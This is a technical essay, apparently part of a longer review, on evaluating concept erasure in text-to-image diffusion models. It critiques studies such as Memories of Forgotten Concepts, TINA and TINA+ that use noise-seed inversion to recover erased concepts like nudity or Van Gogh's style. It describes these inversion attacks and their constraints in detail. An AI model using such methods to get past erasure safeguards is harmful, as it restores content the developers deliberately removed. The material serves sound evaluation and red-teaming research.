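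The unknown $x_t$ appears on both sides of the equation. Standard inversion avoids this by applying the network to $x_{t-1}$ instead, which introduces a small error at each step. Over 50 steps, the errors can add up until the seed no longer reproduces the image. More accurate methods, such as Renoise, refine each $x_t$ several times before moving to the next step.

With small enough steps, inversion follows the probability-flow equation, which can be solved from any latent as long as the network's output changes smoothly with its input. Trained, damaged and random networks all meet this condition. In principle, then, every photograph of a church has a seed in every model, so finding one is not evidence about erasure, and any evidence has to come from the seed's properties.

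### Nine erasure methods and six concepts

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* is the main study of this kind. Its hypothesis is that a model that has forgotten a concept should have no seed that is both likely and able to produce a high-quality image of that concept. The researchers tested models from nine erasure methods, all based on Stable Diffusion v1.4, on six concepts: church, parachute, tench, garbage truck, Van Gogh's style and nudity. Not every method covered every concept. For comparison, they used pictures from COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs.

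They used Renoise to invert each image to a noise seed, with its caption as the prompt, then ran the model forward from that seed. They scored the result by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the pixels match the original more closely, and treated 25 decibels or more as high quality.

To score the seeds, they calculated the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each one under a standard normal distribution. They then compared the distribution of these values for concept images $E$ and reference images $R$ with the distribution $\mathcal{N}$ for ordinary random seeds:

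$$d_{\mathcal{N}}(E,R) = \frac{\text{EMD}\bigl(\text{NLL}(E),\,\text{NLL}(\mathcal{N})\bigr)}{\text{EMD}\bigl(\text{NLL}(R),\,\text{NLL}(\mathcal{N})\bigr)}$$

EMD is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. A relative distance near 1 means that the seeds of concept images and reference images are about equally far from ordinary seeds. Successful erasure should produce a high value. The table gives results for three of the objects.

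| Model | PSNR, church (dB) | Relative distance, church | Relative distance, parachute | Relative distance, tench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited v1.4 | 28.71 | 2.06 | 2.17 | 0.52 |
| ESD | 28.76 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 0.42 |
| EraseDiff | 28.73 | 1.89 | 2.04 | 0.47 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 28.75 | 1.96 | 2.12 | 0.53 |
| SalUn | 28.74 | 1.78 | 1.77 | 0.49 |
| Scissorhands | 28.71 | 2.17 | 2.22 | 1.03 |
| SPM | 28.74 | 2.01 | 2.17 | 0.50 |
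| AdvUnlearn | 28.71 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 0.52 |

ESD's relative distance on parachutes was the highest for any method, at 2.49 in the paper's text and 2.43 in its results table. The researchers interpret this as a substantial overlap between the seeds of parachutes and those of ordinary photographs. Comparing ESD with the unedited model is more informative, and the difference on parachutes is small (2.43 against 2.17). For churches, ESD's value is slightly lower than the unedited model's.

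Values below 1 also need to be compared with the unedited model's score. The researchers suggest that a value below 1 is a sign that the model erased only the text association. But the unedited model scores 0.52 on tench, so a low value on tench must come from the images themselves.

PSNR is even less sensitive to erasure. On churches, it varies by only 0.05 decibels across the eight models, and a detector found a church in 96% of each model's reconstructions. We would expect these results if reconstruction quality depended mainly on the autoencoder and the accuracy of the inversion, which are the same for all the models.

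### Problems with the relative distance

The published distances also appear to be squared. For churches in the unedited model, the paper's table gives 413,700 between concept seeds and ordinary seeds, 201,000 between reference seeds and ordinary seeds, and 39,400 between concept and reference seeds. Under the earth mover's distance, the first distance can't exceed the sum of the other two, which is 240,400. The square roots, 643, 448 and 198, satisfy this rule and are plausible distances in nats. If the published distances are squared, the relative distances are ratios of squares, and ESD's 2.43 on parachutes becomes 1.56, against 1.47 for the unedited model.

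A distance also has no sign. The researchers take a high relative distance to mean that reference images are far more likely than concept images, but it could instead mean that the concept seeds are unusually likely. They report an NLL for only one church, and its value of 23,050 is lower, and therefore more likely, than the average of about 23,250 for random seeds.

Dividing by the reference distance can hide general damage too. Editing a model with EraseDiff to remove nudity raised the distance for ordinary COCO photographs from 210,100 to 2,896,000, which shows that the edit changed how the model handled images in general. Because the distance for the concept images rose by a smaller factor, the relative distance fell from 1.37 to 0.54. Researchers should therefore report the two distances separately and compare each with the unedited model's.

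### Many seeds for one picture

In a second experiment, *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* searches for several distant seeds that all produce the same picture. The researchers started from a random COCO photograph, adjusted its latent until the decoder produced the target picture, and then inverted the adjusted latent to get a seed. They repeated this from at least ten different photographs for each target, with five targets per concept.

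The seeds were far apart. For churches in the ESD model, the average cosine distance between them was 0.62, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. The researchers concluded that fully erasing a concept may be intractable because so many seeds produce images of it.

However, the unedited model gives almost the same spacing, 0.63. The different seeds come from the first stage, where the optimisation finds different latents that decode to similar pictures. That stage involves only the autoencoder, which erasure does not change. The reconstructions were also rougher, at about 23 decibels for churches instead of 28.7.

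The researchers also note that the seeds lie at nearly equal distances from the seed found by direct inversion, as if on a sphere around it. This is expected in 16,384 dimensions, where independent random vectors have almost equal lengths and lie almost equally far from each other.

This experiment contains larger relative distances than the first. ESD scores 4.47 on churches, compared with 2.94 for the unedited model, and 6.57 on Van Gogh's style, compared with 4.89. Erasure might explain this, but it is hard to tell with five target pictures per concept, and two other methods scored far below the unedited model on churches (1.23 for EraseDiff and 0.96 for SalUn).

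### What seed likelihood measures

For a seed with $d = 16{,}384$ numbers, the negative log-likelihood under a standard normal distribution is

$$-\log p(x_T) = \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac12\lVert x_T\rVert^2 \approx 15{,}056 + \frac12\lVert x_T\rVert^2$$

so it depends only on the seed's length. Random seeds have a squared length of about 16,384, which gives an expected score of 23,248 nats with a standard deviation of about 91. Nearly all of them therefore have lengths close to 128.

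The best possible score, about 15,056, belongs to a seed made entirely of zeros. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* reports that this seed gave a poor image with the caption "cat", because training almost never shows the network anything like it. The paper therefore compares scores with those of random seeds instead of treating the lowest as best. This solves the problem of the zero seed, but not the more basic problem that a picture can score the same as noise. If the encoded photograph of a church were multiplied by a constant so that its length became 128, it would score exactly 23,248, which is typical of random seeds.

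Seed likelihood also differs from the likelihood of the image, because it leaves out the stretching term in the probability-flow formula. To see what this can miss, suppose a toy model's seed and output are each a single number, and outputs between 0 and 1 count as churches.

| | Seeds that give churches | Seed of the church at 0.5 | Probability of a church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 24% |
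| Edited model | 0.9995 to 1.0005 | 1 | 0.024% |

The edited model produces churches 1,000 times less often. But the church at 0.5 has the same seed in both models, with the same seed likelihood, and both models reconstruct the church perfectly. Only the stretching has changed, by a factor of 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Seed likelihood doesn't reflect this change, even though it is as large as the fall that destruction required in the earlier example of churches and barns without guidance.

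The study's hypothesis is therefore too strict, because a model can have a likely seed that produces an excellent church and still have lost nearly all of its probability of producing one. Finding such seeds shows that the sampler can still produce churches, but not how likely it is to do so.

### The shuffled church

The researchers themselves suggested that inversion might be too powerful. They cut a church image into patches, shuffled them and inverted the result with a model that had erased churches. The model produced a reconstruction from the scrambled image too. After they put the patches back in order, the CLIP similarity to the word "church" had fallen by only 10%, although an image classifier's score for "church" had dropped from 0.99 to about 0.0001.

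They argue that the test still gives coherent results, because the scrambled image scored worse on both measures. Its PSNR was only 15 decibels, and its seed had an NLL of 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the original. The scrambled image's NLL is about 7 standard deviations above the average for random seeds, and the original's is about 2 below it.

This comparison shows that inversion can distinguish an ordinary image from a scrambled one, at least in this case, but not that the model has retained anything about churches. A network that had learned only the general look of photographs, with their smooth surfaces and continuous edges, would also handle an intact church better than a scrambled one. A scrambled barn would probably do as badly as the scrambled church, so comparing an intact church with an intact barn would be more relevant.

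The outcome also depends partly on the inversion method and its settings. With five refinement rounds per step, Renoise reconstructed one church at a PSNR of 26.3 decibels. With ten, the PSNR fell to 16.9, and beyond a certain number of rounds the NLL dropped sharply. The researchers chose five because it gave both a good picture and a usable seed score. This choice is reasonable, but given this dependence, the base model always has to be inverted with the same settings.

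### Inversion with the empty prompt

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* uses captions during inversion, so it can't separate what the network retains from how it responds to the prompt. *TINA* (text-free inversion attack; Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the empty prompt for both inversion and regeneration. Its guidance scale of 7.5 has no effect because both predictions use the empty prompt. The attack works equally well as a measurement.

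Standard inversion performs poorly without a prompt, so TINA refines each $x_t$ to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of the equation:

$$\lVert a_t\,x_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) - x_t\rVert^2$$

A classifier then checks the regenerated picture for the concept. On a model from which ESD had erased tench, Xiang and colleagues recovered the fish in 70% of cases, compared with 46% when they used too little refinement and 24% when they used EasyInv, another inversion method. A tester who used only EasyInv would have thought the erasure much more thorough, so a failed inversion is weak evidence that a concept is gone.

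Standard inversion with the prompt also did badly, at 30%, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to the erased model's resistance to the prompt. The earlier study casts doubt on that explanation. Its researchers used Renoise with captions and detected tench in 78% of the ESD model's reconstructions, the same rate as for the unedited model. The test images and settings may have differed, but inversion error probably explains at least part of the low score.

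In models erased with other methods, TINA recovered tench in 68% to 78% of cases. Its recovery rate for Van Gogh's style ranged from 44% with STEREO to 80% with SPM. When it failed on STEREO, it recovered the painting's layout but not the brushwork. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO's adversarial training may have disturbed the visual representation of the style, which would be partial destruction. They took the overall results as proof that current methods only hide concepts.

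These experiments followed the protocol of UnlearnDiffAtk and used target images generated by the unedited v1.4. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* follows the same protocol to collect its concept images. If those images were also generated, its relative distance compares generated pictures of the concept with real photographs of other things, which could push the value away from 1 even before erasure. Using real photographs for both sets would avoid this.

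### A network that has learned nothing

A few months later, the same group found a serious flaw. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the inversion on an untrained, randomly initialised network and still recovered recognisable targets. The table shows how often a classifier found the concept in 50 regenerated pictures.

| Inversion on the untrained network | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift |
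|---|---|---|
| Standard, empty prompt | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a noised start | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

The untrained network scored 60% for Van Gogh's style, close to TINA's average of 69.5% on erased models and higher than TINA's 44% on STEREO. Much of what looked like retained knowledge of the style could therefore have come from the inversion procedure.

A network can reconstruct a picture without any knowledge of what it shows. Suppose, as a simplified case, that the network always predicts zero noise. Then $b_t\,\epsilon_\theta$ vanishes, and inversion just multiplies the encoded picture by $a_t$ at each step. The "seed" is the picture itself, scaled down to 7% of its original strength. Sampling divides by the same factors and returns the picture unchanged.

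The relative distance would not detect a network that always predicts zero. All the seeds would have such small norms that their NLLs would lie within about 40 nats of 15,056. Concept and reference images would therefore both be roughly 8,200 nats from ordinary seeds, and the ratio of the two distances would be about 1.00, so the network would appear to remember every concept perfectly.

Xiang and colleagues saw the same collapse in their random network, where latents lost length during inversion instead of approaching the length of noise. TINA+ therefore adds two constraints. One concerns the squared length, which they call energy. If noise is added to a latent $x_0$ in the normal way, the expected energy and its variance are

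$$m_t = \alpha_t\lVert x_0\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha_t)\,d$$

$$v_t = 2(1-\alpha_t)^2 d + 4\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)\lVert x_0\rVert^2$$

TINA+ penalises any $x_t$ whose energy is more than 10 standard deviations below $m_t$. At the final level, the squared length can fall to about 14,570 without penalty, which corresponds to an NLL about 905 nats below average. This loose limit is meant to prevent a severe collapse without affecting ordinary inversions.

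The other constraint is a noised start. Inversion is unreliable at the lightest noise levels, so TINA+ skips the first tenth of the steps and starts from a latent with random noise added directly. On the untrained network, this reduced hits but did not eliminate them. Adding the energy penalty brought both rates to zero.

### What survives the constraints

Most of the hits remained on erased models. The table gives the average rate over eight erasure methods, alongside the average for the prompt search UnlearnDiffAtk.

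| Erased concept | TINA+, average | TINA+, lowest to highest | UnlearnDiffAtk, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 89.5% | 78% to 94% | 49.8% |
| Parachute | 88.5% | 80% to 94% | 56.8% |
| Garbage truck | 79.3% | 66% to 90% | 39.3% |
| Tench | 75.0% | 64% to 82% | 32.3% |
| Van Gogh's style | 66.8% | 46% to 74% | 46.9% |

STEREO had the lowest rate for every concept except tench, where ESD's was slightly lower. The result also held for PixArt, which uses a transformer in place of Stable Diffusion's denoising network. After ESD erased parachutes from PixArt, no images made from ordinary prompts showed one, but TINA+ recovered a parachute in 42 of 50 cases.

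These rates are much better evidence than TINA's because the same procedure scores zero on an untrained network. The erased models clearly contain something that lets them reconstruct churches from seeds of roughly normal length, but it is less clear that this is knowledge of churches. The published results also omit the unedited model's rates. If v1.4 reached only 75% on tench, the erasure would have changed nothing that TINA+ can detect, whereas if it reached 100%, the erasure would have prevented a quarter of the recoveries.

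The energy constraint is also easier to satisfy than the untrained network suggests. Consider a predictor that has learned just one fact about encoded images, namely that their numbers have an average spread of $s$:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;x_t}{\alpha_t s^2 + 1 - \alpha_t}$$

This is the ideal noise predictor if latents are normal random numbers with standard deviation $s$. With small steps, inversion turns $x_0$ into a seed very close to $x_0/s$, which is the encoded church multiplied by a constant. If the photograph has the average spread, its energy matches $m_t$ at every level, so the constraint never applies. The seed has a typical length, and sampling from it reproduces the church.

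A model that contains one number about images and no information about churches would therefore pass both the energy test and the seed-likelihood test. The noised start might still expose it, because the model cannot remove the added noise and would return a grainy church. It is unclear whether a classifier would still recognise the building. The published control covers only a randomly initialised network, which is much easier to rule out than a network that has learned about images in general but was not trained on churches.

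Xiang and colleagues also examined the internal features of ESD models processing the recovered seeds. The seeds themselves showed little grouping by concept, but the features formed separate clusters for tench, church, parachute and garbage truck. The researchers consider this consistent with residual concept knowledge. But each concept's seeds went through a different network, the one from which ESD had erased that concept, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the four networks. Running all the seeds through a single model would separate the two explanations.

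### A more informative inversion test

Inversion can still contribute to an assessment of churches in an ESD-u model if the tester looks beyond the reconstructed picture.

1. Use the empty prompt, and invert real photographs of both churches and other buildings.
2. Put the base model and the edited model through the same inversion method with the same settings. Include an untrained network to check that the method can fail.
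3. Report each group's average NLL with its sign, so that it is clear whether the seeds are too long or too short.
4. Check whether the seeds look like noise. In a random seed, the correlation between neighbouring values should be within a few hundredths of zero. A rescaled photograph will have a much higher correlation.
5. Change each seed slightly and see how quickly the church disappears.

The last step provides some of the information that seed likelihood omits. The tester mixes a seed $x_T$ with fresh noise $n$,

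$$x_T' = \sqrt{1-r^2}\;x_T + r\,n$$

which keeps the length about the same, and generates images for increasing values of $r$. In the toy model above, the base model's church would survive a change of up to 0.5 in its seed, while the edited model's would vanish after a change of 0.0005. If churches in the edited model disappear at a much smaller $r$ than in the base model, and other buildings do not, they probably occupy less of the seed space than before. This is only a rough guide, since random changes explore the neighbourhood of one seed and can't give the total volume.

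### How quickly a concept comes back

Inversion looks for an image that the edited model can already produce. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) instead studies how easily a model can recover a concept after unlearning. It distinguishes short-term forgetting, where the concept comes back quickly, from long-term forgetting, where recovery is harder. The distinction is useful because two models that both fail to produce churches on request may need very different amounts of work to produce them again.

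If recovery involves further training on pictures of churches, the model also learns from those pictures. Quick recovery is then evidence of retained knowledge only if it is quicker than learning a comparable but unfamiliar kind of building from the same number of pictures. Even then, short-term forgetting need not mean that the model was avoiding churches. A model whose representation of churches was only damaged could also relearn them quickly, because it would have less to learn than a model never trained on them.

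## Choosing the reference models and control images

An edited model might denoise church photographs almost as well as the base model does even if it has no representation of churches. Those photographs are mostly stone, sky and straight edges, and a network can learn about all of these from photographs of town halls. A tester therefore needs to know how a model trained without church photographs would score, and how the same edit changes the score on pictures of other things.

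### Why unfamiliar images can score well

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the model Glow on one set of small images and scored it on another. Glow calculates exact likelihoods, so a loose bound can't explain the results. The scores are in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of values in the image. Lower scores mean higher likelihoods.

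| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The model trained on animals and vehicles gave house numbers a far higher likelihood than it gave new pictures of animals and vehicles. The gap was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,300 nats per image. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same pattern in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. However, Glow trained on house numbers did not give the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than new house numbers. For a simplified version of Glow, the researchers traced the effect to the means and variances of the two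 sets of images and the curvature of the model's density. Images with little variation, close to the centre of the training data, can get a higher likelihood than the training data itself.

Their experiments did not include diffusion models, but a very simple denoiser behaves in the same way. Take the predictor from the previous section that has learned only the average spread of encoded images, and set that spread to 1. On a latent whose values have an average square of $v$, its loss per dimension is

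$$\alpha_t^2 + \alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)\,v$$

At noise level 500, this gives 0.28 for an ordinary latent with $v = 1$ and 0.13 for a flat one with $v = 0.25$. If a white chapel under an overcast sky produced a latent that flat, this denoiser's loss on it would be about half its loss on an ordinary photograph, even though the denoiser has no information about chapels.

The table also has some good news for erasure tests, because comparing two models on the same images gave the right answer. House numbers scored better under the model trained on them (2.057) than under the model trained on CIFAR-10 (2.389), and the two models for handwritten digits were also in the right order. Comparing two sets of images under one model gave the wrong answer, so if churches score as well as barns under an edited model, that doesn't show that the model has kept churches.

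Experiments in *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) show how little the second kind of comparison can reveal in a diffusion model. Mandal and Gottwald used five variants of unlearning, two of them based on ESD, to make a large diffusion transformer produce Labradors when given the label for golden retrievers. They then compared losses on training photographs of the two breeds. For every edited model, the probability that a random Labrador photograph had a lower loss than a random golden retriever photograph was only about 0.53, with confidence intervals that included 0.5. The raw losses hardly separated the breeds, even though the edits had changed what the label produced. The published comparison covers only the edited models, so it doesn't show whether the losses overlapped as much before editing.

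The same paper also used variational autoencoders, but their losses differed markedly between the classes to forget and the classes to keep even before unlearning. Mandal and Gottwald therefore left these models out of this comparison.

### Cancelling the background

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) offers a remedy. Alongside the main model $p_\theta$, it trains a background model $p_{\theta_0}$ on randomly altered copies of the same data. The alterations destroy most of the meaningful structure but leave general statistics largely in place. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' likelihoods. If each log-likelihood is the sum of a background part $B$ and a foreground part $F$, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) sets out, the score is

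$$\bigl[B_\theta(x) - B_{\theta_0}(x)\bigr] + \bigl[F_\theta(x) - F_{\theta_0}(x)\bigr]$$

If both models have learned the background equally well, the terms in the first bracket cancel, leaving only the difference in the foreground. In a test on DNA from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, plain likelihood depended heavily on how many of the letters were G or C. The ratio depended on this much less and had a higher AUROC, 0.755, though that is still far from a clean separation.

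Comparing an edited model with its base model also gives a likelihood ratio. The contributions of sky and stone cancel in the same way, but less reliably, because the edit may also have changed how the network handles them. The ratio therefore measures everything the edit changed, and the tester needs further comparisons to isolate the change that concerns churches.

### What each comparison rules out

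The table assumes that someone has used ESD-u to erase churches from v1.4.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Base model on the same photographs | The photographs are simply easy or hard to denoise |
| Edited model on barns, castles and town halls | The edit damaged buildings in general |
| Edited model on dogs and French horns | The edit damaged all predictions |
| Model from which ESD-u erased garbage trucks | ESD-u raises the loss on churches whatever it erases |
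| v1.4 fine-tuned equally long on ordinary captioned photographs | Extra training alone caused the change |
| Untrained network | Any network would pass the test |
| Model retrained without churches | Pictures of other things are enough for a good score |

Related subjects make the best controls for texture and composition, but they can hide part of the erasure's effect. If erasing "church" also makes castles less likely, subtracting the rise in loss on castles removes some of what the tester wants to measure. Results for related and distant subjects therefore need separate columns. Cathedrals and chapels don't belong among the controls, because a thorough erasure should affect them too.

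Models with other classes erased can serve as placebos. A tester could score church photographs with all ten ESD-u models from the object experiment of Gandikota and colleagues. If it made no difference which class was erased, the church model would have a 1 in 10 chance of showing the largest church-specific rise in loss. Repeating this for every class makes the test much stronger, since by chance only about one of the ten models should show the largest rise for the class it was meant to erase.

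The model that only receives extra training should match the erased model in learning rate, number of steps and the weights being trained. ESD's formula can't provide neutral training, because setting the target to the base model's prediction gives zero loss, so the model learns nothing. Ordinary denoising on captioned photographs is the natural substitute, though leaving churches out of those photographs can itself cause some forgetting.

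An untrained network is most useful as a reference for inversion, where its results looked like those of a model that remembered Van Gogh. For denoising loss, we can calculate reference values instead. A network that always predicts zero noise has an expected loss of 1 per dimension on every image, and the simple predictor above has a loss of $\alpha_t$ on latents of ordinary spread. If an edited model's loss on churches is close to either value, it has lost far more than its knowledge of churches.

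### The difference-in-differences formula

The earlier worked example subtracted the rise in loss on other buildings from the rise on churches. Economists use the same calculation to estimate the effect of a policy and call it difference-in-differences. Let $\bar\ell_\theta(C)$ be the average loss of the edited model on church photographs, $\bar\ell_\theta(O)$ its average loss on the controls, and $\theta^*$ the base model. The church-specific change is

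$$D(\theta) = \bigl[\bar\ell_\theta(C) - \bar\ell_{\theta^*}(C)\bigr] - \bigl[\bar\ell_\theta(O) - \bar\ell_{\theta^*}(O)\bigr]$$

The subtraction assumes that general damage would have raised both losses by the same amount, but the damage might instead have raised them by the same percentage. In the earlier example, the loss on other buildings rose from 0.1480 to 0.1500, or 1.35%. A 1.35% rise on churches would be 0.00203, almost exactly the 0.0020 that the tester subtracted, because the two sets started at nearly the same loss.

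Photographs of dogs against a plain background might have a loss of 0.1000 under the base model. A 1.35% rise in that loss is only 0.00135, so subtracting it from the churches' total rise of 0.0030 would leave 0.00165 instead of the correct church-specific rise of 0.00097. With 12 units of $\lambda$, the tester would report a fall of 162 nats instead of 95. The control photographs should therefore have about the same loss as the churches under the base model, at each noise level if possible.

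A placebo model removes another possible error. Perhaps ESD-u makes the network worse at tall vertical shapes whatever it erases, which would harm churches more than barns. Subtracting the result for the garbage-truck model deals with this:

$$D(\theta_{\text{church}}) - D(\theta_{\text{truck}})$$

The base model's losses cancel from this expression, which leaves a comparison of two edited models on two sets of photographs.

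Using more photographs can make the estimate more precise for one edited model, but it can't show how much the result would vary if someone ran the erasure again. Supporting a claim about ESD-u as a method requires several models, each edited with a different random seed. The standard error should then include variation between models as well as between photographs.

### How models score on classes they never saw

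Nobody has retrained Stable Diffusion without churches, but smaller models give a rough idea of what such a reference would look like. In the Glow results, a model trained without house numbers scored 0.332 bits per dimension worse on them than a model trained on them, or about 710 nats per image. For handwritten digits, the difference was about 310 nats. These models were trained on entirely different datasets, so the figures probably overstate the effect of leaving out a single class.

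Murata and colleagues provide a closer match. They trained one diffusion model on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten more that each left out one class. The main model skipped one random class in each pass through the data, so that all eleven received the same number of updates. Otherwise the main model would have had both more classes and more training, and either could have explained its better scores. Each model took roughly 20 hours to train on an H100 graphics card.

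They then scored 2,048 generated images under all eleven models, using the same noise for each. Changes in the ELBO correlated fairly closely with changes in log-likelihood (Pearson 0.820, Spearman rank 0.735). For 68% of images, the class whose absence lowered the score most was the same under both measures.

At first, differences in the random vectors used to estimate the stretching term, and in how the images were split into batches, reversed the sign of some changes in likelihood. Murata and colleagues therefore gave every model the same vectors and batches and averaged over five seeds.

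These correlations support using the ELBO in place of likelihood when both models were trained normally. They don't validate it for a model edited with ESD, because this check compared the main model only with retrained ones. Murata and colleagues also report correlations and rankings rather than the sizes of the changes, so we still don't know how many nats a diffusion model loses on horse images if it was never trained on any.

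Editing with ESD imitates retraining rather poorly. For each generated image, retraining shows which class's absence lowers the ELBO most. Models edited with ESD's erasure loss gave the same class for 61.9% of images, which is worse than the 66.2% achieved by choosing the class most similar to the image according to CLIP. Models edited with a different method, ReTrack, matched retraining for 72.7%. ReTrack trains the network to denoise noisy images of the removed class towards similar images from the remaining classes, which is close to what a retrained model would do, whereas ESD's target pushes away from the class.

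### When an edit goes past forgetting

*Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* uses a retrained model as the reference for likelihood. It trains a small model on handwritten digits plus one picture of a T-shirt, which makes up 1% of the data. It compares several ways of making the model forget the T-shirt with retraining from scratch on the digits alone. The table's fourth column gives each rise in the T-shirt's negative log-likelihood (NLL) as a share of the rise from retraining. The Inception Score measures image quality, and higher is better.

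| Model | T-shirts among samples | NLL of the T-shirt | Share of the retraining rise | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74% | 1.00 | 0% | 9.6 |
| Retrained on digits alone | 0% | 6.17 | 100% | 9.6 |
| Fine-tuned on digits alone | 0.04% | 1.19 | 4% | 9.5 |
| SISS | 0% | 8.09 | 137% | 9.2 |
| SISS without importance sampling | 0% | 8.68 | 149% | 9.2 |
| EraseDiff | Not available | 12.04 | 214% | 5.1 |
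| Gradient ascent | Not available | 15.79 | 286% | 1.3 |

SISS (subtracted importance sampled scores), the paper's own method, continues training on the digits while raising the loss on the T-shirt. The paper counts the two SISS models as improvements on retraining, partly because their NLL is higher. But it also calls retraining the gold standard, and by that standard an NLL above the retrained model's 6.17 is too high. A model that assigns the T-shirt a lower likelihood than a model that never saw it has learned to avoid that picture. The SISS models also had slightly lower Inception Scores.

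Without the retrained model, a tester would probably have ranked gradient ascent first, even though it had ruined the model. A high loss on the erased images, even when it is limited to them, could therefore mean either that the model has lost what it learned or that the edit has added something new that raises the loss on those images.

The model that only received more training on digits produced T-shirts about 18 times less often, but their NLL moved only 4% of the way to the retrained model's value. Ordinary fine-tuning can thus make a picture nearly vanish from the samples while the model still gives it a far higher likelihood than a model that never saw it does. The fine-tuned control in the earlier table is meant to detect this.

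Mandal and Gottwald used retrained models to judge how easily forgotten data comes back. They gave each unlearned variational autoencoder 20 examples of the forgotten class and 50 training steps, then counted how many of its pictures showed that class. They divided the increase in that count by the increase for a model trained from the start without the class. A ratio above 1 means that the count rose more for the unlearned model than for a model with no earlier training on the class.

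The values ran from 0 to 0.32 for the digit 1 in MNIST, and from 1.33 to 1.53 for male faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the models had forgotten the digit but still encoded the male faces. The conclusion about the faces seems sound, although each value comes from a single run and 128 generated images.

The first is less convincing. A model that had merely forgotten the digit 1 should relearn it about as fast as one that never saw it, which would give a value near 1. Lower values suggest that unlearning made the digit harder to learn, much as SISS pushed the T-shirt's likelihood below that of the retrained model. Gradient ascent scored 0, but it damaged the model so badly that the model's Fréchet Inception Distance rose from about 21 before unlearning to 612. The model produced no 1s after relearning because it could hardly produce digits.

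### Photographs the model may have memorised

The choice of church photographs can distort the result as much as the choice of reference model. Diffusion models memorise some of their training images, especially those with many copies on the web. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* uses 45 prompts that make v1.4 reproduce particular training pictures. A much-copied photograph of Notre-Dame could also be memorised. The base model's loss on it would then be unusually low, and an edit that disturbed this memory would raise the loss sharply without much effect on how the model handles churches in general.

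The T-shirt shows how large this effect can be. Retraining raised its NLL by 5.17, which is about 2,800 nats for a 28 × 28 picture if the unit is bits per dimension (the paper doesn't specify). In the same paper's experiment with celebrity portraits, fine-tuning on the other faces barely changed the NLL of the face to be forgotten (1.257 before and 1.240 after). No digit resembles a T-shirt, but a face resembles many others, so a model can still assign it a high likelihood after further training on the rest.

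Photographs taken after the model's release are the safest choice, because they can't have been in its training data. Mandal and Gottwald compared losses on training images and on new images of the same class, and found little difference for most of their models. A tester who has to use older photographs could make the same comparison for churches with the base model. If the training photographs have clearly lower losses, memorisation is a likely cause.

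### Images that favour the base model

Pictures generated by the base model are convenient but tilt the comparison in its favour, because they are by definition what that model considers typical. We can work out by how much. Let $S$ be the set of church images, $P_*(S)$ and $P_\theta(S)$ the concept probabilities of the base and edited models, and $p_*(\cdot\mid S)$ and $p_\theta(\cdot\mid S)$ their distributions over churches alone. For churches sampled from the base model, the average fall in log-likelihood is

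$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_*(x) - \log p_\theta(x)\bigr] = \log\frac{P_*(S)}{P_\theta(S)} + D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_*(\cdot\mid S)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid S)\bigr)$$

The first term on the right shows how much rarer churches have become. The second shows how much the mix of churches has changed, and it can't be negative. Suppose an edit leaves churches as common as before but produces more wooden chapels and fewer Gothic façades. The first term is zero, but the likelihood of the generated churches still falls. Real photographs avoid this built-in penalty because neither model generated them. Murata and colleagues scored only images from their main model. That suits their aim of explaining the model's output, but it would bias an erasure test.

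By the same equation, generated images have one good use, which is to set an upper limit on how much rarer churches have become. Photographs can't provide this limit. The second term is never negative, so the average fall in log-likelihood is at least as large as the first term. If the average fall is only 2 nats, churches have become at most 7.4 times rarer.

The tester has to generate the images from the base model without guidance and with the same prompt as in the test. If that prompt is empty, the tester might have to generate many thousands of images to collect 200 of churches. If the tester uses the ELBO in place of the likelihood, they also have to add the base model's gap between the two to the fall, and that gap may be much larger than 2 nats.

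### Matching captions, backgrounds and texture

Control photographs should be as similar as possible to the church photographs, except that they contain no church. UnlearnCanvas, which Murata and colleagues used for artistic styles, is a good example. It covers the same 20 subjects, such as dogs, towers and waterfalls, in 60 styles, with 20 pictures per subject in each style. If cubism has been erased, the tester can compare the loss on cubist dogs with the loss on crayon dogs, and a difference is unlikely to come from one set having more dogs.

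To build a control set for church images, the tester can match each church with a town hall or castle of the same material, photographed from a similar distance, in similar light and with about as much sky. The tester can then check that the latents in both sets have about the same average spread, and that the base model has about the same loss on both sets at low noise levels, where texture matters most.

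Captions need to be matched too. A photograph from the web might have the caption "St Mary's parish church in the snow", while its control image has only "town hall". The longer caption describes more of the picture, so the difference in loss would depend partly on that extra detail. Using the template "a picture of a …" for both sets avoids this.

Murata and colleagues had a related problem with captions that named the style, because a network can connect a name with a look that the caption doesn't describe. They replaced the names with descriptions such as "energetic composition" or "impasto" (thick paint), and left the names out of the test prompts too. For churches, the description in the synonym list that mentions a steeple and a cross serves the same purpose.

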